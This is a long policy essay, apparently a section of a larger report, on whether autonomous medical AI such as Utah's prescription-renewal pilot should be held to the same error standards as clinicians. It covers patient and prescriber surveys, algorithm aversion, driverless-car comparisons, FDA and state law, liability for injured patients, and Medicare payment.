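*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 adults in the United States to imagine taking a rash to a clinic where AI diagnoses it from a photograph. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that someone would choose it.

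| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
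| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 |

University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that accuracy outweighed every other feature. That result depends on including an AI worse than a general practitioner, which no clinic should be using. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence adds. If the effects are additive, people would prefer the weaker AI with a clinician to the stronger AI without one, but FDA approval of the stronger AI would reverse that preference.

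The clinician in this experiment was only "present", so respondents may have wanted someone to talk to as much as someone to check the diagnosis. Nicholson Price, who co-wrote the study, distinguishes those two jobs. He warned in the university's article that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will always have the training, time or skill to oversee AI for each patient, or be available at all.

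People also seem to assume that checking works. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, surveyed subscribers to the newsletter of the Macular Society, a British charity for people with a disease that damages central vision. They asked people to rank 13 ways of reading the scans that determine whether a patient needs more treatment. 181 people finished the survey, fewer than half of those who started. Respondents cared little whether a person or an AI read the scan first. They cared most about the error rate and whether there was a second reader, and an AI second reader was almost as welcome as a human one.

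By the study's scores, respondents preferred a service with a 20% error rate and a human checker to one with a 5% error rate and no checker. If they took the 20% to mean errors before the check, the checker would have to catch three quarters of those errors for the two services to be equally accurate, whereas the reviewer in the earlier worked example caught 40%.

In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, Yim, Chung and colleagues presented 713 adults in Hong Kong with consultations that differed in accuracy, waiting time, cost and who provided them. To be equally attractive, an AI-only consultation had to cost about US$67 to US$158 less than one with a human clinician, and people disliked AI-only care most where the medical risk was higher. Utah's acne app already saves patients about that much or more compared with a visit to a dermatologist. Low prices might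 therefore persuade some patients to accept AI-only care, although people in Utah may value a clinician differently from people in Hong Kong.

### When the alternative is no appointment

Most of these experiments offered easier choices than a shortage forces on patients. The longest wait for results was two weeks in the Australian study and four days in the Macular Society's, and in the American study everyone with a rash got a diagnosis. None of the three asked people to choose between AI today and a doctor in six months, or between AI and no care.

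Some people already use AI because they can't see a doctor. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of, Seeing a Doctor* (2026) reports that a quarter of 5,660 US adults surveyed in late 2025 had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 16% gave as one reason that they couldn't access a doctor or other provider, and 14% that they couldn't pay for a visit. The share who said they couldn't pay was 32% among those earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% among those earning $180,000 or more.

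Only a third of these people trusted AI's health information, and 4% trusted it strongly. About one in ten said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Even so, 14% skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. A poll by Ohio State University's medical center, reported in Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that the share of US adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Yet 51% had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a professional.

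People who reject AI-only care in a survey may still use AI when it is all they can get or afford. Their use of it is weak evidence that they accept its error rate, because a person who cannot pay for a doctor has not freely chosen AI. Users can also ignore a chatbot's advice, whereas autonomous clinical AI acts on its own decisions.

### What prescribers think

Clinicians are at least as wary as patients. The June 2026 survey in *The Clinician's Veto* covered 136 US prescribers, three quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. Only 32 supported the most popular use, renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex medical needs, and only 19 supported it for patients with complex needs. For high-risk renewals and all new prescriptions, more than 83% were opposed, regardless of how complex the patient's needs were.

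Most respondents came from one university-affiliated hospital system, and the researchers think the polarizing topic probably made the results somewhat too negative. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the bias would have to be very large to hide majority support for something that 5% of respondents favored.

Two thirds of respondents would permit AI to prescribe only if it escalated cases when its confidence fell below a set level, and only if that confidence was calibrated, meaning that software reporting 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. Respondents rated software that escalated on the basis of uncalibrated confidence as less safe than software that never escalated, perhaps because it would reassure people without protecting them. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to have the main responsibility for setting the escalation level.

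The researchers then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that AI had prescribed, and asked how responsible each party was. In all four versions of the story, respondents held the developer, the regulator and the health system more responsible, on average, than the clinician and the patient. They held the clinician more responsible when the AI had escalated the case and the clinician had agreed with it, especially if the AI had reported low confidence. They held the patient least responsible, even though the patient had consented to the use of AI.

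In written comments, the most common worry was that clinicians would still be blamed. One prescriber would never want to use AI if clinicians were held responsible at all, and another thought they should receive extra pay for taking on the liability. Low support therefore reflects concern about liability as well as safety. The researchers didn't ask what error rate would change anyone's mind. One respondent rejected the shortage argument, calling prescribing "not the place we need to try to save clinician time." Another noted that renewal requests help prescribers see when a patient is due for a visit, which they would lose if software handled the requests.

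### Why a machine's mistake seems worse

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use a machine that outperforms people. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarizes the main experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make errors, even when the algorithms were demonstrably better than human judgment. Logg and colleagues, however, identified conditions in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's. Castelo and colleagues found that aversion was stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight.

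Reluctance to use AI can be strong in medicine. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes work by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis from a human provider and 26% for one from AI. Most preferred the human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. One explanation is that people believe an algorithm is less able than a person to account for what is unusual about them. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* calls this uniqueness neglect.

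In the Swedish interviews reported in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women were much readier to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. They accepted that people make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology not to, and saw little reason to introduce it if it did. Lenskjold et al. suggest that human colleagues have built up goodwill and get better with practice. Most approved medical AI, however, is locked, so it gives the same answer to the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one.

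Expecting perfection from software makes no sense if the alternative is a radiologist who misses more cancers. Two of the Swedish women gave a better reason for tolerating less error from AI. They pointed out that its mistakes could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reliably make people more accepting of it. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, watching the algorithm work put people off. Yim and colleagues found the highest AI literacy in the group most opposed to AI. In the Macular Society survey, people who said they knew more about AI were less keen on having it check results. However, these studies didn't follow patients over time, so they don't show whether years of good care from AI would change attitudes. Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of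 trials of AI in breast screening, which suggests that people object less in practice than in surveys.

### The driverless car comparison

Driverless cars provide a longer record of how the public reacts to machines that act alone. In his 2024 interview with MedCity News, Kapoor argued that people still feared the cars because society would not tolerate any mistake by one.

In surveys, people demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked people in China which levels of traffic risk they would accept, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerated. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, traced such demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average.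 Drivers who believe this can see a car that is merely safer than the average driver as less safe than driving themselves. This belief should matter less in medicine, since few patients think they could diagnose themselves better than a doctor, though many may think their own doctor is better than average.

Many people have accepted driverless cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest US operator, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. By this measure, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe, slightly better than the Chinese respondents demanded, although the survey and the company measured risk differently. Kapoor's claim was therefore too strong, since people ride in the cars even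 though some injury crashes still happen.

Despite Waymo's good average, California barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. One could see the ban as the intolerance Kapoor described, but it was also a reasonable response to a repeated error, because the cars share software and any of them might have made the same error the next day. California still allowed the cars on city streets, much as Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and let the rest of the pilot continue.

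It may be harder for medical AI to gain the same acceptance as driverless cars. People notice car crashes, and police and insurers record them, so Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Harm from a renewed prescription can go unnoticed, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often doctors renew prescriptions wrongly, so there is no good baseline for judging an AI's error rate. On the other hand, a wrong renewal mostly endangers the patient who requested the prescription, whereas a driverless car endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

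### Equal or stricter standards

If regulators wait until AI is five times as safe as a clinician because the public will accept nothing less, they will keep out software that is twice as safe. Suppose prescribers wrongly renew 2% of 100,000 prescriptions a year, software would wrongly renew 1%, and the public wants 0.4%. Each year spent waiting for better software means 1,000 extra wrong renewals, and the wait gains nothing if the health system could have started with the 1% version and upgraded later. Kalra and Groves (2017) modeled this trade-off for driverless cars in a RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*. They found that introducing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

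The main argument for holding AI and clinicians to the same standard is that a wrong prescription does the same damage whoever wrote it. People harmed by the software would be easy to identify, while those harmed by waiting would never know that it could have helped them, so public anger is a poor guide to which group is larger. In a shortage, a strict standard does the most harm to people whose only alternative to the software is no care.

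The case for a stricter standard has several parts, and they don't all support the same policy.

Consent matters because people may reasonably refuse a risk even when accepting it would lower the average risk. A patient who expects a doctor and gets software has not agreed to that risk. This supports telling patients what the software does and how often it is wrong, and letting them choose a clinician, but it doesn't justify withholding the software from those who want it. However, patients may face a choice between AI today and a doctor in six months because a government decided not to pay for more doctors.

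Kapoor himself was concerned about redress, and asked how a family could get justice when an algorithm harms someone. Demanding fewer errors would reduce the number of such families but would not help those still harmed, who need someone to be liable.

Repeated errors are a stronger reason for caution. If software makes all its mistakes on one combination of drugs, as in the earlier example, an even lower average error rate would not help the patients who take those drugs. A regulator could instead set error limits for each drug and group of patients, and require that someone be able to stop the software quickly.

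Who bears the harm also matters. If poorer patients get the software and richer patients keep their doctors, equal overall error rates could hide worse care for the poor. A fair test would compare each group's results under the software with its results under the care it gets now. The software would pass easily for some groups, because they now get very little care.

Another argument for strictness is statistical. A pilot of a few hundred cases can't distinguish software that is as safe as a doctor from software that is somewhat worse, so requiring measured results clearly better than a doctor's gives some protection against approving a worse system by luck. But this is a reason to demand more evidence, and the required margin should shrink as the evidence grows.

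Finally, even an unreasonable preference has consequences if people act on it. Pearce and colleagues predicted that 5.3% fewer women would attend screening if AI replaced one of the two radiologists than if both stayed and used it. Sensitivity in the Swedish trial was about 9% higher with AI, so screening would still find about 3% more cancers at that level of attendance. They also predicted a drop of 21.9% if AI were introduced at roughly its 2019 accuracy rather than once it outperformed every radiologist. Screening would then find about 15% fewer cancers, even with the Swedish trial's gain in sensitivity. These predictions come from a questionnaire, and women may behave differently in practice. A health service could test them by introducing the software in some regions first and measuring attendance.

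## Laws, liability and payment

Utah could suspend its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but not federal law. As the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen explains, US states regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices. These roles are usually easy to separate. For example, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a blood pressure monitor, and the state decides who may prescribe lisinopril based on its readings. Software that uses the readings to renew the prescription falls under both state and FDA authority.

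Neither body of law generally requires a clinician to approve what software does. Since 2018, the FDA has allowed software to screen for diabetic eye disease on its own. Allowing software to prescribe is legally harder because federal law also controls who may authorize a prescription drug.

### Two questions about Utah's pilot

Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen asked in the New England Journal of Medicine whether Doctronic's software is a medical device and whether federal law allows software to prescribe.

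If the software is a device, Doctronic would normally need FDA authorization before using it on patients, even in a pilot. The FDA requires "a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2026). Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that the system doesn't appear to have had this review. Whether a product is a device depends largely on its intended use, and it would be hard to deny that this one has a medical purpose. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026), a JAMA article, quotes a statement that the system's assessment "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow."

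Keeping a clinician in the loop can change whether software needs federal review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from device regulation if it only advises clinicians and they can check its reasoning. Software that drafts a renewal for a doctor might therefore avoid review, but it would need review to send the renewal on its own. This gives developers a reason to keep a doctor in the loop even if the doctor catches no errors. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, such exemptions and companies' efforts to avoid device status had let the FDA largely sidestep generative AI. The agency addressed it in 2026 with a discussion paper and a pilot, and in October the AMA urged the agency to match its oversight to the risk.

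The second question depends on the wording of federal drug law, which requires a prescription to come from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug." Without such a prescription, the drug counts as misbranded, which can bring civil or criminal penalties, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Gerke thinks the plain meaning of "practitioner" is a licensed human. Public Citizen considers the question open and says Congress or the courts may have to settle it.

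Utah could reply that states decide whom to license, which is how nurse practitioners came to prescribe, and that this power extends to software. Doctronic could also argue that the physician named on each prescription authorized it by approving the software's rules in advance, much as doctors sign standing orders for vaccines. But that physician may know nothing about the patient, so it is harder to argue that they authorized a particular renewal.

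The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would change federal law to let AI qualify as a prescriber. It is still a bill in the House of Representatives, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. It would cover only AI that the FDA had authorized and a state had permitted to prescribe, so Doctronic would still need FDA authorization.

When Gerke spoke, the FDA had taken no enforcement action over the pilot, and she thought the agency might "look the other way." Other companies can infer from this what the FDA will tolerate for now, but its inaction gives them little protection if it later decides to enforce the rules.

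### The "better than today" standard

On November 13, 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published a roadmap for what it calls "clinical super intelligence." According to the National Law Review, the roadmap is non-binding and doesn't require anyone to adopt AI. CMS wants to start with low-risk uses, work with the FDA on competency-based review of devices, and replace differing state rules with a national standard.

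The roadmap's test for clinical AI is whether it is "better than today." *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes its argument that the risks of AI should be weighed against the "delayed access, inconsistent quality, and avoidable errors of the status quo." This is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no care. But the quality of care today varies between patients, and a national average would hide that variation. If software wrongly renews 3% of prescriptions, a careful clinic 1% and a hurried telehealth company 5%, the software would be better for the company's customers but worse for the clinic's patients.

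Someone also has to measure how good care is today, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often renewals are wrong. CMS plans transparent performance reporting and continuous monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. But in Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*, an official who endorsed the "better-than-today" standard said she didn't want to build "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting." If reporting is too light, no one will know whether a product has met the standard.

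CMS's roadmap cites the early version of Microsoft's diagnosis study, in which the doctors had no reference materials, instead of the fairer version published a month before the roadmap. The AI did much better than the doctors in both, but its lead fell from about 65 percentage points to 47 in the fairer version.

### Licensing software like a clinician

Bressman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that governments license AI much as they license clinicians. According to Penn LDI, device review suits a product that does a limited set of tasks, but one generative model can interpret blood tests, adjust doses and counsel patients, which makes it look more like a practitioner. In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel argued that the shortage of clinicians justifies licensing AI. Wachter and Emanuel both support a license even though they disagree about whether doctors improve on AI's decisions.

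Doctors pass examinations, practice under supervision, work within a defined specialty and can lose their license. Software could go through similar steps, but passing an examination would be weaker evidence of its competence. A person who can answer hard questions about kidney disease will almost certainly notice that a drug list belongs to another patient, but software that answers the same questions might not. A developer can also replace a model overnight, so a license would have to specify which changes require a new test.

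The AMA opposes the idea. In November 2026 it adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, described in AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

The most detailed proposal is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. The bill would create a new kind of healthcare provider, a company licensed to run clinical AI. The state would publish safety benchmarks, and the company would start with a provisional license, normally for two years. It would get a full license if its software performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. The software could prescribe most drugs but not controlled substances.

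That would be a demanding standard if a state enforced it, but other parts of the bill make enforcement difficult:

- The state may require doctors to review a company's first cases, but it doesn't have to. A company could therefore start treating patients with no clinician in the loop.
- If the state misses its deadline, usually 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional license for up to 90 more. It only has to swear that it meets the minimum requirements.
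- A new rule or benchmark that materially restricts the software needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board, as well as substantial evidence of a safety risk. Four seats go to experts in fields such as technology and administration, who could block a restriction that every clinician on the board supported.
- Limits on patient numbers don't apply to people in designated shortage areas who have a doctor's referral or attestation. Tens of millions of Americans live in such areas, so a limit might restrict very little. But patients who can't find a doctor would first have to find one to sign the form.

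The Cicero bill also presumes that clinical AI is allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data. This puts much of the burden of proof on the state, whereas the FDA puts it on the company. The difference matters most for rare harms, because a small pilot can neither reveal them nor rule them out, so whichever side has to supply the proof will usually lose.

The institute tries to avoid FDA review by defining clinical AI as a professional service. A state can't determine by definition whether FDA review applies, and the bill disclaims any power to authorize what federal law expressly prohibits.

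In October 2026, the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. Kallur reports that its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." Under the framework, a hospital would ask what the AI does, what evidence shows that it can do it, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the results. The hospital would revisit the questions about evidence and oversight as results came in. The framework is voluntary and sets no error rate. It allows more autonomy than the policy the AMA adopted in June, which ruled out AI as an autonomous decision-maker.

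| Approach | Is it binding? | What the software must show before it acts alone | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Yes | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | The company |
| CMS roadmap | No | Results "better than today" | Not settled |
| Cicero bill, provisional license | Only if a state adopts it | State benchmarks, or a sworn statement if the state misses its deadline | The company, but the state must justify restrictions |
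| Cicero bill, full license | Only if a state adopts it | Performance at least as good as a prudent clinician's | The company |
| AMA framework | No | Evidence that matches the consequences of failure | The hospital or clinic that uses it |

Unlike Utah's later agreements, none of these general standards includes a number. A single number for all of medicine would make little sense, but without one for each task, two regulators could apply the same standard to the same software and reach opposite decisions.

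### Laws that require a human decision

Other laws require a person to take part in decisions, and some of the clearest apply to insurers. Since 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas's Senate Bill 815 also requires a human reviewer when an insurer decides against a patient, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

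These laws restrict refusals more than approvals, which makes sense for insurance because a wrong approval mostly costs money. The same approach would be a poor one for prescriptions, since approving the wrong drug can kill. Illinois has gone further in mental health care, with a 2025 law that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions unless a licensed professional reviews them.

California has also passed laws on AI used in treatment. According to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026), hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will be accountable for how AI behaves in patient care. That may encourage hospitals to keep clinician review even where the law doesn't require it. A federal standard like the one CMS wants could override some of these state rules.

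The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a clinician on the loop could satisfy it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Europe's existing device rules apply, which have already let ChestLink report normal X-rays without a radiologist.

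### One patient's claim

Kapoor asked how a family would get justice if an algorithm made a mistake. For example, a woman's lisinopril prescription might go through even though a recent blood test showed a dangerously high potassium level, and she could end up in intensive care with an abnormal heart rhythm.

If a doctor approved the renewal, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim. She must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that a reasonable doctor would have acted differently, and that the mistake injured her. If the potassium result was on the screen, she has a strong case. If she wins, the doctor's insurer pays, and she doesn't have to find out how the software works.

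Her case is harder if the software failed to show the result. The doctor can argue that no reasonable reviewer would have known about it. The hospital can argue that it bought a reputable product, and the developer may have a contract in which the hospital agreed to cover the developer's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the AMA proposed dividing liability among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticized such indemnity clauses. A policy the AMA adopted on November 9 goes further, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It calls for vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product injures a patient, and for legal protection for doctors who decline to follow AI.

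Doctors have good reason to want liability moved to developers. Medical Protection, quoted in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), says doctors could face negligence claims for rejecting good advice from AI and also become the "liability sink" for following bad advice. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also objected to shifting responsibility from developers to doctors. But holding doctors liable is convenient for patients, because doctors are easy to identify and usually insured. Moving liability to the developer helps patients only if they can prove that the software was defective, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

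Product liability law can make this easier, because under strict liability she wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But courts in England and Wales have held that software isn't a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Phillips notes that the law would cover AI built into a smart fridge but not, in general, AI sold by itself. The European Union has rewritten its law to include software and to help claimants who face serious technical difficulty in proving a defect. The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

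If no doctor saw the renewal, she could still sue Doctronic in Utah, whether or not the disputed disclaimers in its terms of service are upheld. The company might argue that its software makes half as many mistakes as doctors and so can't be negligent. A court should be wary of that defense. A doctor with an excellent record is still liable for a careless mistake, and accepting the defense would leave every victim of safer-than-human software without compensation.

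The Cicero bill deals with this well. It creates a provider–patient relationship between the woman and the company and holds the software to the standard of a reasonable human clinician. Her lawyer could ask whether a careful clinician would have renewed lisinopril despite that potassium result, and wouldn't need to explain the software's code. The company would also need malpractice insurance, with suggested coverage of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total.

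Other provisions would hurt her. While the company has a provisional license and substantially complies with the Act, the bill caps damages for harms such as pain and suffering, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. A retired woman has no lost wages to claim, so the cap would affect her much more than it would affect a well-paid worker with the same injury. The company's insurance could also run out. If the same fault injured 20 patients and each was owed $500,000, the total would be $10 million. Under the bill, companies must consider the number of patients when they buy insurance, so the state could and should demand much more than $3 million.

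She might also have trouble getting evidence. The company must keep a copy of each version of its software for two years so that officials can replay a decision. But this doesn't apply to parts the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which might be the part that failed. The company's insurance must last a year longer than the deadline for malpractice claims, so in some cases she could still sue an insured company after it had deleted the software that injured her.

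Federal approval could also limit patients' claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most rigorous form of device approval blocks many claims for damages under state law. Most AI devices reach the market through easier routes that give companies less protection. If the new review that CMS proposes gave developers the stronger protection, the woman could lose her claim against the developer and have no doctor to sue instead. Congress could avoid this by stating that authorization doesn't block patients' claims.

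Another option is a fund that pays injured patients without requiring them to prove fault, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries. A charge on each renewal could pay for it. If compensation for a serious injury costs $300,000, the charge would be $3 at one injury per 100,000 renewals and $30 at one per 10,000. Doctronic charged $4 for a whole renewal at launch. A company can sell renewals for so little only if serious injuries are very rare or most injured patients never get compensation.

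Kapoor's question was about more than money, because families usually also want to know that the mistake won't happen again. A state can revoke a careless doctor's license, and it can suspend software. Suspending software protects more people at once, but everyone who depended on it then needs another way to get their medication. The Cicero bill sensibly requires each company to have a plan for closing down.

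### Paying for care without a visit

Hospitals need a way to get paid for using clinical AI, as well as permission to use it. US insurers have traditionally paid a fee for each service, and the fee often depends on a clinician's work. Medicare's outpatient rates also reflect supplies, equipment and staff time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. Palmer (2026) writes in *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software* that CMS can price a cotton swab or the wear on a scanner much more easily than an algorithm.

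This can make autonomy unprofitable even when it works. The table uses hypothetical figures for a clinic that treats one patient's high blood pressure for a year. Each visit costs the clinic $80, the software costs $50, and both arrangements bring the blood pressure under control.

| Arrangement | Clinic's costs | Profit if paid $100 per visit | Profit if paid $300 for controlled blood pressure |
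|---|---|---|---|
| Four visits | $320 | $80 | −$20 |
| Software and one visit | $130 | −$30 | $170 |

Using more of its doctors' time earns a clinic more if it is paid by the visit, but less if it is paid for the result. Payment for the result doesn't require the clinic to remove the clinician, though. If a doctor approved 12 of the software's dose changes, at $10 per approval, the clinic would still make $50, although it would make more without the approvals.

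Medicare started a 10-year program of this kind, ACCESS, in July 2026. It pays companies for improving patients' chronic conditions instead of for each service. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reports that the government is expanding the program rapidly. *The government wants AI doctors*, a post on Empirical Health's company blog, puts the payments at $200 to $400 and claims they are too low to run the service mainly with people. In the hypothetical clinic, four visits would lose money at $300. But a nurse who phoned patients might cost much less than four visits, so the payments don't prove that only AI can provide the service.

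Companies paid for results also have a reason to concentrate on the results that determine their payment. Raising a patient's lisinopril dose may help a company earn the blood pressure payment, while checking the patient's potassium only adds a cost. If software makes these decisions alone, this incentive could affect every patient's care. Medicare could reduce the danger by also basing payment on kidney injuries and hospital admissions, and by adjusting payments so that companies don't avoid the sickest patients.

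The other approach is to pay for the software itself. In 2026, CMS proposed treating 36 billing codes as "software as a medical service," and Bettelheim reports that Medicare recognized the category in a November payment rule. This would help products that don't fit the existing rates, but a fee for each use encourages hospitals to run cheap software on as many people as possible. Medicare could also keep paying a price based on a doctor's labor after software takes over most of the work. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs at first, but he thinks later savings will justify this (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

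Better payment might not be enough to get autonomous AI adopted. Autonomous eye screening has had its own billing code since 2021, but few clinics used it in the first three years. Bettelheim adds that rural hospitals and those serving poor patients may lack the money and staff to adopt AI at all, although the clinician shortage gives them the strongest reason to use it.
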